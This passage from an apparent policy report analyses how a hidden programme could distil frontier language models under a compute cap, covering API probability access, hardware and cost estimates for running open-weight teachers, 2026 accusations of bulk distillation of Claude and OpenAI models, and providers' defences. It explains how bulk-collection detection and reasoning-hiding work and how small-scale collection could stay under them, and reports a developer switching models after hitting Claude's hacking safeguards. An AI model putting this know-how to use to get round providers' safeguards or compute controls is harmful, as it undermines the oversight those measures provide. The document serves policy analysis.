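| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | Scores for arbitrary text, here the student's | Generally not |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working connections to models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, and found that 23% returned token probabilities, for at most 5 to 20 tokens per position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) gives the documented limit as 20 for both OpenAI and Google. Supported options differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, according to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, so a documented option may not work with the strongest ones.

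Twenty tokens would be enough for most purposes. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the student's 16 most likely tokens held at least 93% of the teacher's probability on average, and that training on those alone preserved at least 96% of the improvement. An API returns the teacher's most likely tokens instead, which suits forward KL. Reverse KL needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's most likely tokens, as Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains.

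The greater obstacle is that commercial APIs generally give probabilities only for text their own model has just written. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models returned probabilities for their own output but could not score text supplied by the user, and that the other closed models tested returned no usable probabilities.

An outsider could try to get around this by sending the student's text repeatedly, one token longer each time, and requesting the next token's probabilities. A 5,000-token trace would take 5,000 requests and about 12.5 million input tokens. At $1 per million tokens, scoring the roughly 300,000 attempts in the Thinking Machines run would cost almost $4 million. The method would also work only if the API continued the student's text exactly where it stopped.

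Sending probabilities for the whole vocabulary is impractical. With Qwen3's vocabulary, the probabilities for a billion tokens of text would fill about 300 terabytes at two bytes each. DeepSeek instead stores the output of each teacher's last layer and recomputes the probabilities when it needs them, which requires part of each teacher's weights.

### Models that cut text differently

Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. This causes two problems for methods that compare the models' probabilities. A token in one model's vocabulary may not exist in the other's. The models may also split the same text in different places. If one treats "distillation" as a single token and the other as two, their predictions cover different pieces of text. SFT avoids both problems because the student's own tokenizer splits the teacher's text.

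Hou and colleagues found that the mismatch between vocabularies matters less than it seems. In three pairs of models from different families, the shared tokens made up only 39–65% of the combined vocabularies. But the shared tokens are the common ones, and 86–97% of the tokens the students wrote lined up one to one with a teacher token. The researchers trained only on those positions. With an 8B teacher from IBM's Granite family, a Qwen2.5-7B base model's average score on mathematics and coding tests rose from 29.6% to 47.4%. Adding feedback on the mismatched stretches made the results worse in all 18 settings they tried. A hidden programme could therefore choose its open-weight teacher and its base model separately.

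### On-policy training with text alone

Some newer methods let the student learn from its own attempts even when the teacher returns only text. Chi and colleagues at Microsoft trained a second model, called a discriminator, to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's. They then used RL to train the student to write answers that the discriminator classified as the teacher's, while continuing to train the discriminator to tell the two apart.

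The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a closed OpenAI model, and the student was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On a test of everyday chat graded by GPT-4o, the student scored 52.1 after distillation, against 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat and 50.6 for a student trained by SFT on the teacher's answers. The student had already scored 50.0 before distillation, so the test showed little difference between the two models to begin with, and the final score is not evidence that the student had become as capable as GPT-5-Chat.

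*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results in mathematics. For each question, the teacher writes four solutions and the student writes eight. The teacher compares them and lists 4 to 12 criteria, such as "correctly factorises the expression". It then checks each of the student's solutions against the list, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward for RL.

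| Qwen3-4B after training with Qwen3-30B-A3B as teacher | Access | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| SFT | Text | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| On-policy distillation with token probabilities | Probabilities | 47.9 | 38.8 |
| On-policy training with criteria | Text | 63.3 | 55.9 |

The criteria-based method needed 1,600 training examples and 5.5 hours to match the best AIME 2024 score of the probability-based method, which took 15,400 examples and 34.4 hours. One reason may be that a teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. On a fixed set of attempts, the criteria usually ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, while the teacher's probabilities more often did the reverse. The criteria-based method also worked with a closed teacher, GPT-5.2, bringing the same student to 65.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 27.5% for the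 discriminator method.

These results are an exception to the rule that efficient distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, but they probably overstate what the student learned. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long reasoning trace, and the experiment started from the mode without one. The model already scores 73.8% on AIME 2024 in its reasoning mode, so much of the improvement may come from eliciting an ability that Alibaba had already given it. The method also requires access to the teacher throughout training, because the criteria depend on the student's latest attempts and can't be collected in advance. The owner of a closed model could therefore interrupt the training by closing the account.

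### What access to the teacher is worth

The methods that use the least compute generally need the teacher's weights or its owner's cooperation. A hidden programme can get weights only for open models, so it can use every method to copy from those, but it can usually buy only text from closed frontier models. The best open-weight model is therefore an attractive teacher even when a closed one is stronger.

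For small students, though, the saving in compute is not decisive. If the Thinking Machines estimates hold, bringing an 8B model to 70% on AIME 2024 takes about 175 H100-days by SFT alone and 40 with on-policy distillation. With 48 H100s, SFT would take less than four days and on-policy distillation less than one, both within this report's limit for modest compute. Withholding token probabilities makes copying less efficient but does not push a student of this size over a compute cap.

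## The hardware needed to run an open model as teacher

Anyone can download an open-weight teacher for free, but running one takes far more memory than running a student. DeepSeek-R1 is a good example because DeepSeek published the model's size and the GPU time it spent creating the students' training data.

### Fitting R1 into memory

DeepSeek released R1's 671 billion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each, so the weights take up 671 gigabytes. Data-centre GPUs usually come in servers of eight. The table shows which servers can hold R1 and which can hold Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from 2026.

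| GPUs | Total memory | R1 (671 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s or H800s | 640 GB | No | No |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | Yes | No |
| 16 H100s or H800s | 1,280 GB | Yes | No |
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | Yes | No |
| 16 H200s | 2,256 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes |

R1 uses only 37 billion parameters per token, but the set it uses changes from token to token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts and use eight of them per token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that the model chooses these experts at every layer for every token. A trace of several thousand tokens therefore uses most of the experts, and a server writing many traces at once needs nearly all of them at every step.

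The server also needs working memory. A model stores some intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. R1 stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, at two bytes each:

576 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

A trace of 5,355 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's dataset, needs about 0.38 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s have 457 gigabytes left after loading the weights, which in principle is enough for about 1,200 traces at once.

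### What DeepSeek's 5,000 GPU-hours produced

DeepSeek spent 5,000 H800 GPU-hours creating the data, or $10,000 at $2 per hour. That is 13 days on 16 GPUs, the smallest H800 cluster made of whole servers that can hold R1. The finished dataset has 4.31 billion tokens, so the rate was

4.31 billion / (5,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 240 kept tokens per second per GPU

At 74 billion FLOP per token, this is less than 2% of the chip's peak speed.

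DeepSeek's public service was much faster. According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, each eight-GPU server that generates answers produced 14,800 tokens per second, or 1,850 per GPU. This figure excludes the separate servers DeepSeek uses to process prompts. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) puts the whole service's output at 168 billion tokens in 24 hours. The service used about 1,800 GPUs, so each averaged roughly 1,070 tokens per second.

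Creating the data therefore produced one-eighth to one-quarter as many tokens per GPU as the public service did. Rejected samples may explain much of the difference, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not state whether the 5,000 hours include them. The hours may also include the time DeepSeek-V3 spent checking answers.

### Why a small cluster is slower

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. It can use the same read for every text in progress, so it generates more tokens per second when it works on many texts at once. Mixture-of-experts models need especially many texts at once because each token uses only some of the experts. With 256 texts in progress, each of R1's experts handles only eight on average.

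DeepSeek's solution, described in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), is to spread the experts over many servers. Each GPU then holds only a few experts, which leaves more memory for texts in progress, and each expert receives work from the whole cluster. LMSYS reproduced this on 96 H100s and reported about 2,800 output tokens per second per GPU in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). A programme with 16 H100s can't spread the model nearly as widely.

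Chips with more memory make up for some of this. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens per second per GPU when each user receives 50 tokens per second, and its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982. These figures include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. The highest rates were much closer, at 1,376 for the H100 and 2,965 for the H200. A teacher has no users waiting for replies, so a hidden programme could aim for these higher rates.

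The work takes even fewer servers with newer chips. NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* reports a maximum of over 30,000 tokens per second for R1 on a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. At that rate, one server could generate as much text as DeepSeek's whole dataset in 40 hours.

### The cost of 1,000, 17,000 or 800,000 traces

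The table assumes 5,355 tokens per trace and DeepSeek's rate of 240 kept tokens per second per GPU, for datasets the size of those used for s1, Bespoke Labs' model and DeepSeek's students.

| Traces | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Time on 16 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.4 million | 6 | $12 | 23 minutes |
| 17,000 | 91 million | 106 | $210 | 6.6 hours |
| 800,000 | 4.3 billion | 5,000 | $10,000 | 13 days |

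For a thousand traces, the only real obstacle is having enough memory to load the teacher. For 800,000, generating the data took about three to four times as many GPU-hours as training the 32B student, even though writing the kept tokens took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and training the student took roughly 2 × 10²¹. A cap on FLOP alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a programme needs its chips.

### Lower precision

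Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight halves the memory. R1 would then need about 336 gigabytes, or somewhat more in practice because some parts usually stay at higher precision. Eight H100s can easily hold that. For Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 models, the *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* lists a minimum of 16 H200s at eight bits, and the *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s at four bits.

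Running the teacher at 4-bit instead of 8-bit precision can reduce its quality only slightly. In NVIDIA's tests of R1, both versions scored 80.0% on AIME 2024. The 4-bit version scored 69.2% on GPQA Diamond and 94.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% and 95.4% for the 8-bit version. For distillation, a slightly less accurate teacher mostly means discarding a few more wrong answers.

Speed depends more on the chip. Blackwell GPUs can calculate directly with 4-bit weights, while older ones must first convert them to a higher precision. A user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model that it generated 16.8 tokens per second for a single request, and attributed that speed to this conversion. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports 118 tokens per second on 16 GB300s, which are Blackwell chips.

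The 16 H200s generated a total of 147 tokens per second while handling 54 requests at once, or about nine per GPU. The weights filled 103 of each GPU's 141 gigabytes, and the working memory had room for only 58 traces of 5,355 tokens. At 147 tokens per second, 1,000 such traces would take ten hours, 17,000 would take a week and 800,000 would take 11 months. A skilled team could probably do better, because the setup was not fully tuned and throughput was still rising at 54 requests.

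### Running the teacher from ordinary server memory

A programme without enough GPU memory can keep most of the weights in a server's main memory, which is much cheaper but slower. With R1 stored at four bits, the server has to read 18.5 gigabytes of weights for each token. A server that reads 500 gigabytes per second can therefore generate at most about 27 tokens per second when working on one text.

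Real speeds are lower. In early 2025, the free program KTransformers ran a 4-bit R1 at about 9 to 14 tokens per second, according to its developers, using 382 gigabytes of main memory and a single consumer GPU. At 10 tokens per second, 1,000 traces would take six days, 17,000 would take three and a half months, and 800,000 would take nearly 14 years. One such server is therefore enough for a dataset like s1's, and 15 servers, none of which would look like an AI cluster, could generate 17,000 traces in a week.

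### Open-weight teachers in late 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in the October ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. It scored 46 on the company's index, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the strongest models that people could already download were DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot had released the weights by late November, and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

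The table includes GLM-5.2, the version before GLM-5.3. Prices are for the developers' own services.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Weights | Smallest hardware by memory | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | About 1,560 GB | 8 B300s or 16 H200s | $2.00 / $10.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 744 GB at 8 bits | 8 H200s | $1.40 / $4.40 |
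| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion (16 billion) | 552 GB at 8 bits | 8 H100s, with little room to spare | $0.15 / $0.60 off-peak |

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with the same number of parameters, so it should need about as much memory. The developers of vLLM report that K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s. Eight B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short, according to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs. Older chips also work in larger numbers. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran K3 on 32 H100s at $64 an hour. A hidden programme with a few dozen H100s could therefore run the largest open-weight model available, though perhaps slowly.

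Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported in July that Alibaba had previewed a model of similar size, Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights. At four bits per parameter, the weights would take up at least 1,200 gigabytes, too much to fit in the memory of eight H200s.

A better teacher does not always need more memory. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4.1 Flash outperforms the older and larger V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company began phasing out V4-Pro in September. V4.1 Flash also activates only 8 billion parameters per token to process input and 16 billion to generate output. MiniMax's M3.1-Flash is even less demanding, and vLLM (2026) provides instructions for running it on four recent GPUs.

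Buying text from a hosted service requires none of this hardware. The output for a dataset the size of DeepSeek's would cost about $2,600 from V4.1 Flash at the off-peak price in Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists that model at $10 per million tokens, which would bring the cost to about $43,000. A thousand traces would cost $3 from V4.1 Flash or $54 from Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures leave out rejected answers and the small cost of reading the questions. DeepSeek spent about $2.30 per million tokens kept to create its own data, so buying text from a much newer model can now be cheaper.

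Newer models may write much longer answers, though. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 averaged 43,000 output tokens per task in tests, many of which involve long sequences of actions. At that length, 1,000 traces would cost about $190 and 800,000 about $150,000.

The host of a model can see a customer's requests and refuse them. But any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, so a programme that loses access to one host can try another.

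### Whether the teacher or the student sets the cluster size

A programme can run the teacher first and then train the student on the same chips, so the cluster only has to be large enough for the more demanding job. With R1 at eight bits and a 32B student, both jobs need 16 H100s. With a smaller student or a larger teacher, running the teacher takes more chips than training the student. Kimi K3, for example, took 32 H100s in Hyperstack's setup, twice as many as full training of a 32B student. On-policy distillation can need a larger cluster, because the teacher has to score the student's answers during training. If the programme buys the teacher's text, it only needs enough chips to train the student.

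Memory is also easy to overlook in rules that require owners to register large clusters. A threshold based on arithmetic speed would treat eight H200s like eight H100s, although only the H200s have enough memory to hold R1 at eight bits.

For mathematics, a much smaller teacher is often enough. Qwen3-32B did slightly better than R1 on AIME 2025, and its weights take up about 65 gigabytes at 16 bits. Two H100s can hold them and still have plenty of working memory left.

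A large teacher is more useful for tasks that depend on knowledge. Qwen3-32B scored 68.4% on GPQA Diamond, while the larger GLM-5.2 scored 89% in Artificial Analysis' tests. But a very small student may not be able to learn much of that extra knowledge.

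## Distillation of closed models through their public interfaces

The strongest models are closed, and outsiders can use them only through a chat page or an API. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused eight Chinese developers of collecting the output of closed models in bulk to train their own. These accusations are the main public record of this kind of distillation. They concern well-equipped companies training large models, whereas a hidden programme would work on a far smaller scale.

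### The accusations and the replies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An exchange is one request and the model's response. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, said the three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered a wider range, including data analysis and operating a computer. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000. In some of these, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria,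 and such grades can serve as rewards for RL.

Later reports gave much larger figures. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter of 10 June, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives over 151 million for May to July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

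Also in September, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and dates their campaigns to at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges, Anthropic in February | Exchanges, Anthropic in September | Period of the September figure | Named by the agencies |
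|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | Yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | No |
| SenseTime | – | No figure | – | No |
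| StepFun | – | – | – | Yes |

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which the company had first observed in early July. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. OpenAI's own wording is fairly cautious, calling the activity "consistent with" distillation.

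Alibaba did not answer requests for comment from Reuters or the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, before they reported on the June letter. The Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

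China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies on 9 September. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson also accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies use distillation too. Those companies mostly distill their own models or have the owner's permission, while the American complaint is about copying without it.

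### Checking the evidence

Outsiders cannot verify the figures because only Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence is what one would expect if the accusations were true, but Anthropic competes with the accused companies and advocates export controls on chips, which it argues the distillation campaigns undermine.

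In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described the 16 million exchanges as ones that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, labels the figures allegations by the provider.

Still, the general claim is probably true. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported campaigns by Chinese companies, and developers would be unlikely to ignore a cheap method that works as well as the published experiments suggest. The details are less certain, particularly how many exchanges ended up as training data.

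Many exchanges had other purposes. Zhipu sent Claude over 3 million requests in ten days, mostly to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the answers for training. MiniMax also used Claude for its everyday programming, according to the agencies. When a model works on a long programming task, each step can be a separate exchange, so one finished example may take dozens of exchanges.

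The agencies' list of teachers conflicts with the models' release dates. It names twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The last two also came out after the period the agencies give.

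DeepSeek reused the names for later versions, such as R1-0528 in May 2025 and V3.2 near the end of that year, so the list may refer to those. But the agencies also cite the distillation as a reason DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading. That figure is for the original V3, which could have learned from GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not from the listed models that did not yet exist.

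The list for Moonshot contains another oddity, GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI released it with open weights under a permissive licence, so developers can train on its output without secretly collecting it.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the amount of text a company collects is a poor measure of how much it gains. In the experiments on competition mathematics, the first thousand traces produced most of the improvement, and hundreds of thousands more added much less. Anthropic makes a weaker claim than the agencies, attributing the Chinese companies' rapid progress "in significant part" to American models.

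Distillation cannot have replaced pretraining, which these companies did themselves. Suppose that all 151 million exchanges became training examples of 2,000 tokens each, and that the student had 22 billion active parameters, like the largest Qwen3 model. One pass over the data would take

6 × 22 billion × 302 billion ≈ 4.0 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 1,100 H100-days. By the same rule, pretraining the largest Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 120 times as much. The length of the examples is a guess, but examples ten times as long would still take less than a tenth of the pretraining compute.

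Distillation also does not explain everything that happens after pretraining. DeepSeek published its RL method for R1, and other groups used similar methods to improve Qwen2.5-32B without a teacher. OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model when DeepSeek was developing R1, did not show its reasoning traces. DeepSeek states in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3's pretraining data, but acknowledges that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore distill a closed model to some extent without querying it. DeepSeek's statement does not cover the data used in later fine-tuning.

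The case for a large effect is stronger for programming and tool use, which most of the campaigns targeted. Examples of long tasks done well are scarce on the web, and a company without a strong model has to pay people to write them or generate them through expensive RL. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved both skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled student can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the examples contain little about either. That would fit the experiment in which traces from a number game improved a student's science scores, but Anthropic gives no figures for comparison.

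Benchmark scores are inconclusive. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. It estimated from a chart that the American lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The lead grew again while, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling American models. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

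Without distillation, the lead might have grown even more, or by about the same amount. SCSP credits Chinese companies with real engineering progress and concludes that converging scores do not establish what caused the convergence. A proper test would be to train the same base model twice, once with the collected exchanges and once without. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own data.

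Distillation may also have effects that a comparison of current models would miss. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it gives a company a better starting point for developing later models, because AI now helps with AI research. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude directly for such research, to build RL environments and study model architectures. Such help is hard to separate from ordinary use of a good programming assistant.

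In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models because of it. On the present evidence, distillation probably saved these companies time and money in the later stages of training, while much of their models' capability came from their own pretraining and RL. The agencies' stronger claim may be true of some models, but the volume of exchanges cannot establish it.

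### How providers defend their models

Providers' three main defences are hiding the reasoning, detecting and blocking bulk collection, and altering the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that companies typically obscure their models' full reasoning. Claude, for example, returns a summary. This withholds the part of the output that student models learned most from in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

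OpenAI tested this defence on programming and defensive security tasks and reported the findings in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, dated 20 November. O'Shei (2026) summarises them in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Students trained on the exact traces did better than students trained on summaries, even after both had some additional RL. OpenAI's own testers also tried to extract hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

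However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem effective right after distillation fail once the student receives further RL. OpenAI may have got a different result because it used only a little RL. If so, hiding the traces increases the compute needed for copying but does not prevent it. With 48 GPUs, a programme would need about 16 days to do as much RL as Alibaba did on Qwen3-8B, whereas fine-tuning on a thousand ready-made traces takes under an hour.

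To detect bulk collection, providers look for large numbers of similar requests and for accounts that act together. In Anthropic's example, a request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Detection is difficult because ordinary customers also ask models to explain their reasoning, grade answers and write example data. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation method has harmless uses.

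Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was 10 to 100 times lower, which is the same range. Anthropic can count only the data collection it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

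Even a reduction of this size might leave enough to train on. It would cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to between 1.5 and 15 million, which is still more than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its six students. But not all of those exchanges would contain usable reasoning, and a company training a frontier-sized model for many kinds of work probably needs more examples than DeepSeek did.

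The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. Small factual errors may not hinder distillation much, because student models in Li and colleagues' experiments learned almost as well from reasoning traces that contained them. Disrupting the order of the reasoning impaired learning far more, but a distiller would notice it more easily. Any such method also gives worse answers to honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects.

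Hiding the reasoning also has a drawback for customers. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need the traces because these are often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. A distiller blocked from copying one model may also switch to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model.

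The most complete defence is to withhold a model from the public. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected users can access. A compute cap that let companies keep using their best existing models only internally would therefore expose those models to less distillation than one that let companies sell access, unless someone stole the weights.

### A thousand examples instead of millions

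Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits copying as well as original development. This is plausible for the accused companies, whose student models, such as Kimi K3, are among the largest open-weight models. The argument is much weaker for a 32B student trained on a thousand examples, which takes only a few GPU-hours to train once the base model exists.

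Detecting high request volumes would not prevent someone from training such a student either. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, a thousand exchanges took about 29 seconds. The more than 3,500 accounts involved averaged up to about 860 exchanges each that day, nearly enough per account for a whole dataset of this size. Anthropic's example of a suspicious pattern involves tens of thousands of requests. Cost is no obstacle, since a thousand responses of 5,355 tokens cost about $270 at Claude Fable 5's price.

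Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle because it affects every request, however few there are. A small programme that buys answers from a closed model gets the solutions and perhaps a summary, but not the failed attempts and corrections that make a small dataset so effective. It could try to make up for this with RL, though that would take much more compute. Or it could use an open-weight teacher, which shows its full reasoning and which it can run without anyone else seeing the requests.

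That choice means using a weaker teacher. But a small student may be unable to absorb most of the difference, and some of the closed models' ability may reach it anyway. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot has published K3's weights. If the accusation is correct, a hidden programme that learns from K3 benefits from a closed model without sending it a request. Better defences could slow the improvement of future open-weight teachers, but would not affect those that people have already downloaded.

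## Tests of what small distilled models fail to learn

A small student model may be unable to learn everything a strong teacher can do. Early experiments suggested that students learned little beyond the teacher's writing style. Training on reasoning traces taught them more than style in mathematics and programming, but small students still know far fewer facts than large models and have more difficulty with long tasks.

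### The 2023 imitation study

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on text from ChatGPT and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT itself. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Meta's first LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had already posted online.

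About 70 crowd workers compared models' answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

The imitation model's high ratings came from its style. After training, it wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13% before, and 98% of its answers sounded authoritative, up from 57%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, it gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

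The clearest results come from Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples resembling the test | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one narrow task is feasible, but that copying ChatGPT as a whole would take an enormous dataset or a better base model. They believe that fine-tuning, which used about a thousandth as much data as pretraining, mainly elicits what a model already knows. The table probably exaggerates both effects, because the test accepts only exact matches to the reference answer. General conversations teach a model to answer at length, while the 6,000 examples taught it to answer in a few words.

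### What reasoning traces changed

Later distillation results contradicted the conclusion that cheap imitation does little for problem solving. Wani and colleagues list Llama 3.1 8B at 10% on AIME 2024 and 30.4% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's distilled version of that model scored 50.4% and 49%. Even the 4.7 million tokens of reasoning traces used for s1 improved mathematical problem solving, which 150 million tokens of chat data had not done.

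One reason is that the traces contain the failed attempts and corrections that polished answers leave out. Another is that base models had improved greatly, which supports the 2023 study's main advice to build better base models. That study found that a larger base model helped much more than extra imitation data, and LIMO's poor results on an older Qwen model also suggest that the base model matters.

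The warnings about facts and human ratings still apply. Gudibande and colleagues added that training a model to repeat facts it does not know may teach it to guess. Their more reassuring finding, that imitation models became less toxic as they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests, has held up less well. Training on Ren and colleagues' mathematics traces weakened refusals, so what a student model learns about safety depends on the examples.

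### When the student is too small for long traces

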